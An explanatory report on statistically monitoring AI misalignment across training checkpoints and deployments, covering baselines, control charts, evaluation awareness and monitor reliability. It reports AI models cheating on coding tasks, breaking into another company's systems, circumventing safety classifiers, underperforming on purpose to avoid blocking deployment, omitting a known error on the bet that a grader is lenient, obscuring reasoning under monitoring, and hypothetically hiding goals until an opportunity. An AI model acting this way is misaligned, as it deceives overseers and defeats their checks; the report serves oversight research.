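The reading that takes little compute can come from the model's weights instead of its answers to questions. Schreiber and Goldstein describe work by Fierro and Roger, who could detect emergent misalignment during training, without any behavioural test, by comparing the direction of the weight changes with a known misalignment direction. So far the evidence covers only models with about 7 billion weights.

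Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* applies the two-stage idea to a whole fine-tuning process. The developer audits the model at several points. If a test gives a warning sign, the developer tests many checkpoints and runs finer or more expensive versions of that test. The developer then looks for the cause, rewinds training as far as necessary and trains again. For example, tests on partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 showed that the model was cheating on coding tasks, and Anthropic partly corrected this by adjusting the fine-tuning.

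Rewinding works only if the checkpoints exist, so it makes sense for developers to save them much more often than they test them. If the model is safe at the start and misaligned at the end, the developer can test the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Among 40 checkpoints, this finds the onset in at most six tests. The search is reliable only if misalignment persists once it appears, but in the experiments by Rao and colleagues it appeared and then disappeared within one run.

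### What developers disclose

Anthropic tests models during training, but its public descriptions are vague about when. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company tested "multiple" snapshots with safety training, multiple snapshots without it, and the final release candidate. These tests mainly concerned dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and Anthropic took the highest score that any snapshot achieved. This is a cautious way to estimate the upper limit of a model's capabilities, but the highest scores alone don't form a time series. According to thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a check for deliberate underperformance also pooled its data, drawing 1,000 transcripts from a mixture that included two partly trained snapshots and the final one.

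Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, comes closer to monitoring over time. Anthropic says its decisions about catastrophic risk consider both the release candidate and the trends leading up to it. The card also reports that, when the model's internal use was monitored, attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, along with rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions, a rate comparable to that of Mythos 5. Since that could mean 1 in 11,000 or 1 in a million, outsiders would need the counts and the number of completions, as well as the dates, to turn such figures into a time series.

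OpenAI's o3 provides a more informative series. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of cases in which the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2 to over 20 per cent during one stage of reinforcement learning. The paper also warns that signs of scheming, where a model covertly pursues its own goal, can increase during training and then disappear. Testing only the final model would miss signs that had disappeared, whereas in the seven insecure-code runs it would at least have found the misalignment.

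When a company uses its own models internally, the share of activity it monitors matters as much as how often anyone checks the results. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI reported that less than 0.1 per cent of traffic went unmonitored. But its monitors of model reasoning were not running on the cybersecurity evaluations from which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to training and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

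Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get the same kind of access as employees. These evaluators could test intermediate checkpoints and inspect the developer's own results for a tendency that rose and then suddenly fell. In simple early versions, the evaluators could supply tests for the developer to run on its checkpoints alongside training, so that the release isn't delayed.

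The two assessments so far were short. In March 2026 one employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found that the monitoring missed some traffic completely. METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's arrangement is meant to be ongoing.

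Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. California already requires developers to give the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. Quarterly reports can help hold a developer to account, but a fine-tuning run can go wrong within four steps, so early warning would depend on evaluators having continuous access and a clear agreement about whom to alert when a reading looks wrong.

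## What to compare a reading with

A reading can look wrong only against a baseline, which is a set of reference readings with their normal spread, and the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Williams and colleagues found hateful content in 39.0 of every 100,000 ChatGPT answers from GPT-5.4. That is more than three times the rate for the original GPT-5 and more than twice the rate for GPT-5.2, the release before it, but almost the same as the rate for GPT-5.1. A developer could therefore report a sharp rise by comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2, or no change by comparing it with GPT-5.1.

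### Five possible baselines

| Baseline | What a difference can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model before fine-tuning | The total effect of the training run | Harmless training also moves many readings |
| The previous release | What changes for users at the switch | Data, method and size may all differ |
| A matched run on harmless data | The effect of what the data contain | It takes extra training runs |
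| A collection of past runs | Whether the reading is unusual | It takes many similar runs |
| The same deployment's early weeks | Changes in use or settings | It misses anything already wrong at release |

The model before fine-tuning is the easiest baseline to obtain because its checkpoint is already saved. But a difference from it may reflect little more than the amount of training, as the safe advice about extreme sports showed. Comparing with a matched run, such as Schreiber and Goldstein's copies trained on secure code, removes most of this problem.

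A single matched run doesn't show what is normal, because runs on the same data with different random seeds give different readings. If those readings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the gap between a new run and one matched run has a standard deviation of 1.4 points by chance alone. Comparing the new run with the average of four matched runs reduces the standard deviation of the gap to 1.1 points.

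A developer can compare a new run's reading with the readings from n harmless past runs of the same kind. If the new run is also harmless, the chance that its reading is the highest is 1/(n + 1). An alarm for a record reading therefore has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent with 19 past runs and 1 per cent with 99. A developer who checks every checkpoint should compare the new run's highest reading with the highest reading from each past run.

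The previous release is the natural baseline for deciding whether to switch users to a new model, but it may have passed only a limited check. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers accept or reject model versions during reinforcement learning and compare later versions with the accepted ones. Of the 14 training frameworks it compares, 13 include tools for validating capabilities and 5 for choosing which version to keep, but none includes tools for auditing risks. Unless the developer adds such an audit, a version can become the reference because it is more capable.

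The developer has to decide when a new deployment's baseline period starts and ends. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's rates from day 7 to day 21 after release. Skipping the first week leaves out some of the people who are only trying out the new model. But two weeks provide only two weekly readings, too few to estimate how much the rates normally vary.

### When no earlier model is comparable

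A new architecture can leave a developer without a baseline for internal measurements. A trait direction contains one number for each activation in a layer, so a direction from a layer with 4,000 activations can't be applied to a layer with 5,000. Even if the sizes match, two models trained from different random starting points use their activations differently, so activations at the same position don't have the same meaning in both models.

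Behavioural rates are easier to compare, but a new model may have opportunities to misbehave that the old one lacked. A model without a web browser can't pretend to have used it for a search, so its rate of zero is no guide to how its successor will behave. Williams and colleagues warn that their results across the GPT-5 series are not evidence that their forecasts would still hold after a sudden change in what a model can do.

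A new training method changes what a normal run looks like. Because drift levels off much sooner under full fine-tuning than under LoRA, a harmless full fine-tuning run could look alarming at step 10 if compared with past LoRA runs.

A developer can connect an old series of readings to a new one by changing one thing at a time, for example by training the old architecture with the new method. This is more practical with small models than with the largest ones. Otherwise the developer has to start a new series and judge it by fixed limits until there are enough readings to show what is normal.

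### Variation within one deployment

Williams and colleagues measured how much violation rates vary within a single deployment by dividing the earlier GPT-5-series deployments into weeks, excluding weeks with less than half the usual number of conversations. They then compared this variation with the change from one deployment to the next. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between successive models, but above the 75th percentile, the changes between models were larger.

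Because measurements vary from week to week within a deployment, a modest difference between two releases may be due more to which weeks the developer sampled than to the models. But Williams and colleagues caution that OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during these deployments. Some of the variation may come from those changes to the product rather than from changes in what users asked.

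Random sampling probably adds to the variation too. The study used about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations from about seven weeks, or about 27,000 a week if evenly spread. At the measured rate for hateful content, that gives about five violations a week. Chance alone would make two such weekly counts differ by a factor of two or more over a third of the time. The rate for a whole deployment is less noisy because it comes from many more conversations, so the comparison may exaggerate how much the true rates vary from week to week.

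### Drift that doesn't come from the model

A change in what users ask can look like a change in the model. Suppose 10 per cent of conversations are about health and have 5 violations per 1,000, while the rest have 1 per 1,000. The overall rate is 1.4 per 1,000. If health conversations grow to 30 per cent, the overall rate rises by 57 per cent to 2.2, even though the rate within each group hasn't changed. Weighting each group's rate by its original share of conversations brings the overall rate back to 1.4.

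Decoding settings, which control how the program picks words from the model's probabilities, can have an even larger effect. Suppose a violation depends on a single choice between two words, and the model gives the harmful one a 1 per cent probability at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 raises the odds to the power 1/0.7, which cuts the probability to 0.14 per cent. A developer who overlooked the change in temperature would think the model had become seven times safer.

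The instructions around a model can also change between tests. When Anthropic tested earlier models as coding agents, it added a reminder to each file the model read, telling it to consider whether the contents were malicious. Before testing Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that the reminder no longer helped and removed it. In the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic warns that the results for older models differ from those in earlier cards because it updated the evaluation.

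Changes to a grader are especially hard to notice because they leave the model's answers untouched. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* compared the scores of the same Claude models in successive Anthropic system cards. The scores for misaligned behaviour tended to rise from card to card as the automated audit and the model that judged the results changed. EleutherAI interprets the rise as better detection, but a judge that wrongly flagged more harmless behaviour would also raise the scores.

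### Keeping the measurement fixed

The main remedy is to use the same prompts at every reading and keep the rest of the test fixed, including the system prompt, decoding settings and grader version. A developer should still measure live traffic, because a fixed set of prompts can't show what new users are asking. If the rate rises in live traffic but stays flat on the fixed prompts, the cause is probably a change in the users or the settings.

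When the grader has to change, the developer can score the same saved outputs with both versions.

| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Last month's outputs | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| This month's outputs | 2.2% | 3.3% |

A developer who compared last month's published figure with this month's would see a 65 per cent rise, from 2.0 to 3.3 per cent. But in each row the new grader flags 1.5 times as many outputs as the old one, and in each column the share of outputs flagged rises by only 10 per cent. If the ratio between the graders differed from row to row, the change of grader would be affecting the two sets of outputs differently, and no single correction would make the old series comparable with the new one.

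EleutherAI proposes extending this to a grid of models and tests of different ages. If newer tests eventually stop finding more misbehaviour in an old model, the rate they settle at is an estimate of its true rate, and the gap between that and the original test's rate shows how much the original test missed. To build the grid, a developer needs to save the old models, tests and working environments. Web searches are difficult to save in a repeatable form.

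A stored baseline can also be wrong. Williams and colleagues recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7. Against the wrong figure, GPT-5.4's rate of 322.3 would have looked like a fourfold increase, but the real increase was 20 per cent. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's published scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the test. It also updated some of its alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions to the system card. Keeping the raw outputs makes errors in a baseline much easier to find and correct.

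### Whether ChatGPT got worse in 2023

Comparing model versions on identical prompts can still be misleading, as an early public dispute shows. In the summer of 2023, many users complained that ChatGPT had got worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* Accuracy at judging whether certain numbers were prime fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, and the share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent.

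Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that all the numbers in the test were prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June version nearly always answered that it wasn't, so neither could tell primes from composites. In the programming test, the June version had started adding formatting marks around its code, and the test treated those marks as part of the program.

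GPT-4's behaviour had changed, which would have caused problems for a user whose software ran the code directly. But the results did not show that the model had lost the ability to recognise primes or write programs. Testing it on non-prime numbers too, and removing the formatting before running the code, would have made this clear.

### Testing older models again

Developers can avoid relying on old scores by testing older models alongside the new one. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic ran an automated audit in which one model probes another in about 1,600 scenarios, twice each, and a judge model scores the behaviour. Anthropic ran the same audit with the same judge on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, and reports that Opus 5 had the best overall alignment scores.

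Anthropic says the scores are mainly useful for comparing models. The judge scores every conversation on almost every kind of misbehaviour, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for political propaganda. The average therefore depends heavily on the mix of scenarios, and a low average does not mean the behaviour is equally rare in deployment.

Testing models side by side can also show that a new one is worse. On an unchanged set of harmful computer tasks, Opus 4.8 refused 81.7 per cent of attempts, compared with 89.3 per cent for Opus 4.7. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 more willing to start a task without considering whether its purpose was harmful. In a later audit, Anthropic reports slightly more misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5.1 than in an Opus model.

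A comparison between models is fair only if the test doesn't favour one of them. Anthropic used an automated attacker, trained against Sonnet 4.6 and other older models, to measure how often hidden instructions could hijack a coding agent. A single attack succeeded 12.7 per cent of the time against Sonnet 4.6 and 7.0 per cent against Opus 4.8, both with extended thinking. Part of that gap may exist because the attacker was trained against Sonnet 4.6.

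Fixed tests also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic says one older set of attacks has become less informative because its latest models resist nearly all of them, so the measured differences between models are noisy. When that happens, the developer needs to introduce a harder test and run both the old and new tests on the same models for a period.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

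A developer with a baseline still needs a rule for deciding when a reading is too far from it. A control chart, which Walter Shewhart developed for factories in the 1920s, sets a limit using the baseline's average μ and standard deviation σ. Usually, a reading triggers an alarm if it goes above μ + 3σ, and factories also watch for readings below μ − 3σ. If weekly violations average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, the upper limit is 130.

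The standard deviation should come from the observed differences between normal weeks. If violations were independent, it would be about the square root of the average count, or 10 for an average of 100. If changes in what users ask make the real standard deviation 20, a limit of 130 is only 1.5 standard deviations above the average and causes about 3.5 false alarms a year.

A control chart is slow to detect small, lasting rises because it judges each reading separately. A cumulative sum, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the excesses:

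S = max(0, S + x − μ − k)

Here x is the new reading and k is an allowance, usually half the rise that the developer wants to detect. S starts at zero, and the alarm sounds when it exceeds a threshold h. With μ = 100 and k = 5, readings of 108, 112, 104 and 111 give S values of 3, 10, 9 and 15. None of those readings is unusual by itself, but S keeps growing if similar readings continue. Resetting S to zero whenever it becomes negative prevents a long run of low readings from hiding a later rise.

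The table gives the average number of weeks until an alarm, assuming independent readings that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The cumulative sum uses k = 5 and h = 50.

| True weekly average | Control chart | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (no change) | 741 | 930 |
| 110 | 44 | 10 |
| 140 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The cumulative sum detects a 10 per cent rise about four times as fast as the control chart and gives fewer false alarms. The control chart is slightly faster at detecting a sudden large jump, so it makes sense to run both. Both methods give more false alarms than the table shows if each week's reading resembles the last.

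### Tests that allow continuous checking

Ordinary significance tests assume that the developer decides in advance when to look. A developer who tests the accumulating data ten times at even intervals, each time at the 5 per cent level, has about a 19 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, and a false alarm is eventually certain if the checking continues indefinitely.

A sequential test avoids this by keeping a running measure of evidence. Suppose the baseline is 1 violation per 1,000 answers and the developer wants to detect a rise to 2 per 1,000. This measure, E, starts at 1. After each answer, the developer multiplies E by the probability of that result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the baseline rate. A violation doubles E, and a clean answer multiplies it by 0.998/0.999.

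If the rate has not changed, the expected value of E stays at 1 however long the test runs. By Ville's inequality, the chance that E ever reaches 100 is then at most 1 per cent. The developer can therefore check E after every answer and raise the alarm if it reaches 100. If the rate has doubled from the start of the test, E takes about 12,000 answers on average to reach 100.

The sequential test becomes slower to detect a change after a long normal period, because E shrinks. After 100,000 answers at the baseline rate, E would typically be so small that detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 91,000 more answers. A cumulative sum avoids this problem because S never falls below zero, but it will eventually produce a false alarm. The sequential test is therefore better suited to a trial of limited length, such as the first month after a release, and the cumulative sum to a deployment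 with no fixed end.

### False alarms across many series

False alarms across many series also add up over time. If a developer checks 20 series every week, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the expected number per year is

20 × 52 × 0.01 = 10.4

Staff who investigate ten false alarms a year may start to ignore the system. The developer could cut that to about one a year by lowering the false-alarm rate to roughly 0.1 per cent per check, but the chance of catching a one-week rise of three standard deviations would then fall from 75 to 46 per cent.

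Another option is to fix the total chance of error and divide it among the series. In their search for new kinds of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues allowed a 5 per cent chance of missing any kind above their detection limit, and divided it among up to ten kinds, at 0.5 per cent each. They were limiting missed detections, but the same division works for false alarms. A developer may reasonably give the most serious violations a larger share.

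The figure of 10.4 is an average, and the alarms may occur together. If a dozen unrelated series rise in the same week, the developer should first check whether someone changed the grader, the sampling or the system prompt.

### When the baseline moves

Updating the baseline regularly keeps it relevant as users and products change, but it can hide a slow rise. Suppose a violation rate grows by 2 per cent a week, and the alarm sounds if a reading is more than 5 per cent above the previous week's. Ignoring random noise, the alarm never sounds, even though after a year the rate is 1.02⁵² ≈ 2.8 times its original level.

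A cumulative sum has the same weakness if the developer resets μ every week, because a weekly rise of 2 per cent never exceeds an allowance of 5 per cent. The cumulative sum gives an alarm in week 9 if μ stays at the original 100 and k and h are the same as before. By then the rate has risen by about 20 per cent. The control chart with a fixed limit of 130 gives an alarm in week 14.

The same thing can happen across releases. If each new version may be up to 20 per cent worse than the one before, five releases can multiply the violation rate by 2.5 without breaking the rule. Anthropic mostly compares its models with recent ones. Its tests of attacks on coding agents compared Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.7, but the equivalent table for Opus 5 omits Opus 4.7. A developer should keep at least one old model as a permanent reference and set a limit on the total change from that model.

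A recent baseline is still useful for detecting sudden changes, so the developer can compare each reading with both a recent baseline and the permanent reference. The developer should replace the permanent reference only for a recorded reason, and should use the old and new references together for a while. Resetting the reference after every unexplained rise would make each higher level the new baseline.

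### Thresholds before any serious failure

There are no past examples of the most serious kinds of failure, so a developer can't use them to learn how high a reading gets beforehand. The developer can still use harmless runs to set the false-alarm rate. If staff can investigate 12 alarms a year from 20 series checked weekly, each check can have a false-alarm rate of about 1.2 per cent. But nobody can tell from harmless runs what share of real failures the alarm would catch.

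A second guide is how much would be lost by each of the two possible mistakes, investigating a false alarm and ignoring a real danger. If an investigation takes C days and would prevent a loss equivalent to L days if the danger is real, it is worth doing when the probability of real danger exceeds C/L. For an investigation that takes 2 days and a failure equivalent to losing 1,000 days, this threshold is 0.2 per cent. The probability of real danger is hard to estimate. Failures that researchers produce on purpose help only partly, because they can show how likely a reading is when there is a failure, and treating that as the probability of a failure given the reading would be the prosecutor's fallacy.

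Less serious incidents can substitute for failures that have not happened. In August 2026, IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* placed three recent incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 of a scale for loss of control. A developer could use such a scale to set separate alarm thresholds for the lower levels, where there are some incidents to count. But these thresholds would give early warning of serious failures only if minor and serious incidents tend to increase together, and the evidence for that is weak so far.

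Simulation is another substitute. EleutherAI modelled what happens as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. It counted an outcome as bad if more than 10 per cent of that work came to resist human oversight, a limit it calls somewhat arbitrary. Things went well in 35 per cent of the simulated futures. EleutherAI then tried a simple alarm that checked whether observed misbehaviour was above today's level once AI was contributing as much as people to AI development.

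With no alarm, the chance of a good outcome rose from 35 to 60 per cent, and with an alarm it fell to 29 per cent. An alarm therefore raised the chance of a bad outcome only from 65 to 71 per cent, which is a small change for a signal that might lead a developer to halt its work. The same check worked better at a later stage, when AI was contributing five times as much as people. The chance of a good outcome was then 79 per cent without an alarm and 22 per cent with one. EleutherAI considers the parameters behind these numbers very uncertain. In the simulations, every good future had a bad counterpart whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of it, so a low reading could never establish that things were going well.

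For the gravest violations, a developer doesn't need a statistical threshold, because a single confirmed case is reason enough to stop and investigate, however low the rate has been in previous weeks. One example is an agent trying to insert malicious code into a public software project, as one did in AISI's tests.

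## When the model or its training changes the measurement

A series can mislead even when the developer keeps the prompts, settings and grader fixed. The measured violation rate can fall without real improvement because the model recognises more of the tests, because training has pushed down the measured number itself, or because the monitor detects fewer of the violations. Each cause needs a different remedy, and a model that deliberately hid its intentions could get around most of these remedies.

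### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, whether or not it says so. If a is the share of test answers in which the model is aware, then

measured rate = a × (rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (rate when unaware)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of tests it doesn't recognise as tests and 2 per cent of those it does. If the share it recognises rises from 20 to 60 per cent, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls by more than a third, from 8.4 to 5.2 per cent, even though the model's disposition hasn't changed.

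Awareness can rise during ordinary training. A September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that o3's stated awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one stage of training. OpenAI's follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), explains that this stage aimed only at capabilities, included no alignment tests and came before any safety training. Removing examples that mention a test may not prevent the increase. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, researchers on the same project filtered such examples out of a short training run, and awareness still rose.

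Measured misbehaviour can rise with a model's awareness of being tested. OpenAI also tracked a broader habit it calls metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model's work. One test checks whether a model underperforms on purpose after being told that a high score will block its deployment. Between the end of o3's capabilities training and its release, metagaming on this test rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent of samples, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. A developer therefore has to measure how awareness affects the results of each test.

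The effect can also be small. *Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* describes earlier work by Goodfire and AISI on open models, in which about 3 to 6 per cent of answers to harmful requests mentioned a possible test. Those answers were 3 to 18 percentage points more likely to be refusals. Even the highest of these figures would raise the overall refusal rate by only about 1 point. Part of the gap may also come from the prompts, since a blatantly harmful request is easier to recognise as a test and easier to refuse. Comparing answers to the same prompt that do and don't mention a test removes that problem. When the researchers did this for OLMo, the gap varied a great deal between checkpoints.

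Calculating the violation rate only from answers that don't mention a test corrects poorly for test awareness if the model often recognises tests without saying so. In the example above, if the model mentioned the test in only half the cases where it recognised one, the violation rate among the remaining answers would still fall from 9.1 to 6.6 per cent as awareness rose.

A model can mention being tested far less often than it is able to recognise a test. Williams and colleagues gave finished GPT-5.2 conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test or real use. The copy identified 98.9 to 100 per cent of traditional tests, depending on the type, and wrongly labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations as tests. Its clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py". In its own reasoning during the tests, GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment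 test in 26.8 per cent of samples from tests for scheming and in none of the samples from capability tests.

In an extreme case, a model would recognise tests as well as that detector does, never misbehave when it thought it was in a test, and misbehave 10 per cent of the time otherwise. Traditional tests would then show a violation rate of at most 0.11 per cent, while the rate in deployment would be about 9.5 per cent. GPT-5.2 may not recognise tests unprompted as well as it can when asked, so the real gap could be much smaller.

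Models can also mention being tested less often while getting better at recognising tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 mentioned being in a test less often than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5 in its automated audit, and that the reason is unclear. But when AISI asked models to tell real deployment data from synthetic copies, Opus 5 was right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 72 per cent for Opus 4.7. A developer who tracked only what the models said would have concluded that their awareness of tests was declining.

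### Training on the measured quantity

A series also becomes weaker evidence when the developer uses it to choose a checkpoint. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true violation rate of 5 per cent, and the developer measures each with 400 answers. By chance alone, the lowest of the ten readings will average about 3.3 per cent. If the developer releases that checkpoint and reports its reading, the violation rate will appear to have fallen by a third.

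Measuring the chosen checkpoint again on new examples removes this bias. In ordinary machine learning, *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) compared checkpoints on 150 examples, fixed the choice, and only then tested it on 945 others. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the checkpoint with the best validation score may not be the best on unseen tasks.

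If a measurement has shaped the reward, repeating it on new examples is not enough to show how much the model's behaviour has improved. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 10 per cent of answers, a monitor catches half of these violations, and training penalises every answer that the monitor flags. The measured rate starts at 5 per cent. If training removes only the violations that the monitor catches, the true rate falls to 5 per cent. If the model instead replaces them with violations that the monitor misses, the true rate stays at 10 per cent. The measured rate falls to zero in both cases, and would also be zero if the same monitor were used on new examples.

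Some experimental evidence supports this concern. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues of monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. These monitors caught more cheating than monitors that saw only the model's actions, but training against them led the model to obscure its reasoning. OpenAI warns similarly about training against probes.

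The usual remedy is to keep some measurements out of training. For example, a developer could set rewards with a grader of final answers, and reserve a probe and a separate set of scenarios for judging the result. This helps most when the reserved measurements catch violations that the training measurements miss. A second grader that misses the same violations adds little, even if it was never used to set rewards.

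It is also hard to keep a measurement fully separate from training. If a reserved test reveals a problem, the developer will change the training data and try again. Suppose a misaligned model has a 20 per cent chance of passing the test by luck. If the developer makes five independent attempts and none fixes the problem, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one model passes. OpenAI describes a slower version of this process, in which developers turn misbehaviour they catch in deployment into new tests and then improve the model's scores on them.

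A developer should therefore record every decision that depended on a reserved test, and replace the test after a few such decisions. A failed test is still a good reason to stop a release, but a later pass on the same test is weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt.

### Monitors that lose accuracy

A monitor can also become less accurate even when nobody has trained a model against it. Duzan and Cooper Stickland tested this with coding tasks that left the choice of software library open. They first recorded which library a model chose, then added a passing remark against that library, such as a complaint about how its maintainers treat contributors. When the model switched libraries, a monitor based on GPT-5 read its reasoning and judged whether the remark had influenced the switch. The researchers told the monitor which remark to look for, which made the task easier.

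They ran the test on checkpoints of two models that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks with known loopholes. The right-hand column is the product of the other two.

| Checkpoint | Runs with a switch | Switches the monitor detected | Detected switches as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B, before this training | 41% | 75% | 31% |
| OLMo 7B, step 100 | 28% | 42% | 12% |
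| OLMo 7B, step 1,200 | 22% | 25% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, before this training | 77% | 88% | 68% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, step 400 | 59% | 92% | 54% |

In OLMo, the remarks changed the model's choice about half as often by the end, but the share of runs in which the monitor detected a switch fell by more than 80 per cent. A developer who saw only the monitor's results would have greatly overestimated the improvement. In GPT-OSS, the monitor's detection rate stayed between 88 and 94 per cent, so its results followed the behaviour closely.

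Duzan and Cooper Stickland warn that each checkpoint has few cases and call the OLMo trend suggestive rather than conclusive. If a monitor detects two switches out of eight, for example, its detection rate is 25 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 7 to 59 per cent. The two models also differ in size and length of training, so the comparison doesn't show why only one of them became harder to monitor.

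The developer can check for this loss by planting known influences at every checkpoint and measuring the share that the monitor detects. Dividing the flagged rate by that share corrects the series if the planted cases are as hard to detect as the real ones, but they may not be. On everyday choices such as booking a flight, the monitor detected 62 per cent of switches when the prompt told the model to act on a detail and hide that it had done so, but only 16 per cent when the same detail appeared as a casual aside. A developer who calibrated on the first kind and monitored the second would underestimate the true rate by a factor of about four.

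A developer's instructions can also make a monitor less accurate. A system prompt with an instruction to focus on practical factors reduced detection of the casual asides from 16 to 5 per cent, but the asides still changed the models' choices almost as often. A developer might add such a prompt to reduce bias, without considering its effect on the monitor.

Changes in vocabulary can have a similar effect. During o3's training, words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" increasingly referred to oversight or grading outside the scenario. OpenAI needed extensive manual review to find these terms, and a monitor with a fixed keyword list would have missed them.

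Probes need recalibrating more at some training stages than at others. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) extracted a direction that separates tests from real use at each of four training stages in two OLMo models. Between the base model and the first fine-tuned version, the direction turned by about 44 degrees in the smaller model and 34 in the larger one, but it turned by less than 4 degrees between any later stages. After the first round of fine-tuning, a probe from the base model would therefore need the checks described earlier, though later versions might need little adjustment.

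### A model that behaves well until it can do otherwise

All of these problems can occur without the model intending anything. But suppose a model has goals that its developer would reject, and deliberately behaves well until it can act on them without interference. Its violation rate would stay low, its answers would stay the same when someone reworded the prompts, and it would describe itself as harmless. The failure would come when an opportunity appeared. Nothing in the model would have to weaken first, so the behavioural time series need not change beforehand.

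This is a serious objection because a developer expects flat series from a safe model. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the model is hiding its goals. If a safe model would produce flat series 99 per cent of the time and a model hiding its goals would do so 95 per cent of the time, flat series lower that chance only to 1.9 per cent. More data of the same kind doesn't help much unless the two kinds of model would eventually behave differently in the tests. Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 5 system card that its assessments "could be fooled by a sufficiently clever model".

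Looking inside a model could reveal that it distinguishes tests from real conversations even when its answers don't show it. Heidari and colleagues found an internal difference between the two in all six open models they studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer, while at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign of test awareness. But the internal readings barely predicted which answers would mention a test, with rank correlations below 0.19. The test and real prompts also differed in topic and format, which may account for some of the separation.

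Anthropic used a more detailed method that translates activations into short descriptions in ordinary language. In one case, an early version of Opus 5 was checking expenses and found that two rules would count the same receipt twice. In its written reasoning, it planned to include both charges and mention the overlap. The descriptions of its activations at that point included "maybe the grader is lenient", although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without mentioning the overlap.

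That example shows that internal readings can reveal reasoning a model does not write down, but not how common such reasoning was in the released model. Anthropic mostly examined transcripts that other monitors had already flagged, and it used activations from an earlier version. Recognising a grader is also different from having a hidden goal. To calibrate a probe for hidden goals, a developer would need models known to have them, and the seven-trait monitor did badly on kinds of failure missing from its calibration data. A drift reading would also miss a hidden goal the model already had at the first checkpoint.

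Evaluators can also test the model on traffic it can't distinguish from real use. The detector that flagged nearly all traditional tests flagged 5.1 per cent of conversations in Williams and colleagues' simulated deployments as tests, almost the same as for real traffic. In the extreme case above, the violation rate would be about 9.5 per cent in simulated traffic, the same as in deployment. Realistic traffic therefore works fairly well for measuring a model that behaves differently only because it recognises tests.

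It helps much less with a model that is waiting for a rare opportunity, since such a model would also behave well in ordinary conversations. Williams and colleagues also note that graders often need to read the model's reasoning to detect deception, which will become harder if that reasoning becomes less clear. OpenAI notes that a model that behaves well only when it believes someone is monitoring it could misbehave in the parts of a deployment where it thinks nobody is.

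A third reply is that a model is unlikely to hide its intentions perfectly from the start of training. It would first have to learn what its developer looks for, and it might make mistakes along the way. Testing many checkpoints gives the developer more chances to catch those mistakes. Anthropic had automated tools summarise about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of Opus 5's training, and found no clear evidence of unexpected coherent goals.

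How reassuring this is depends on how often a model would give itself away. AISI used 1,482 samples in one of its tests of Opus 5. If a model gave itself away once in 1,000 opportunities, a test of that size would have a 77 per cent chance of catching it at least once. If it did so once in 10,000, the chance would be 14 per cent. Both figures assume that every sample offers a real opportunity and that the grader recognises when the model gives itself away.

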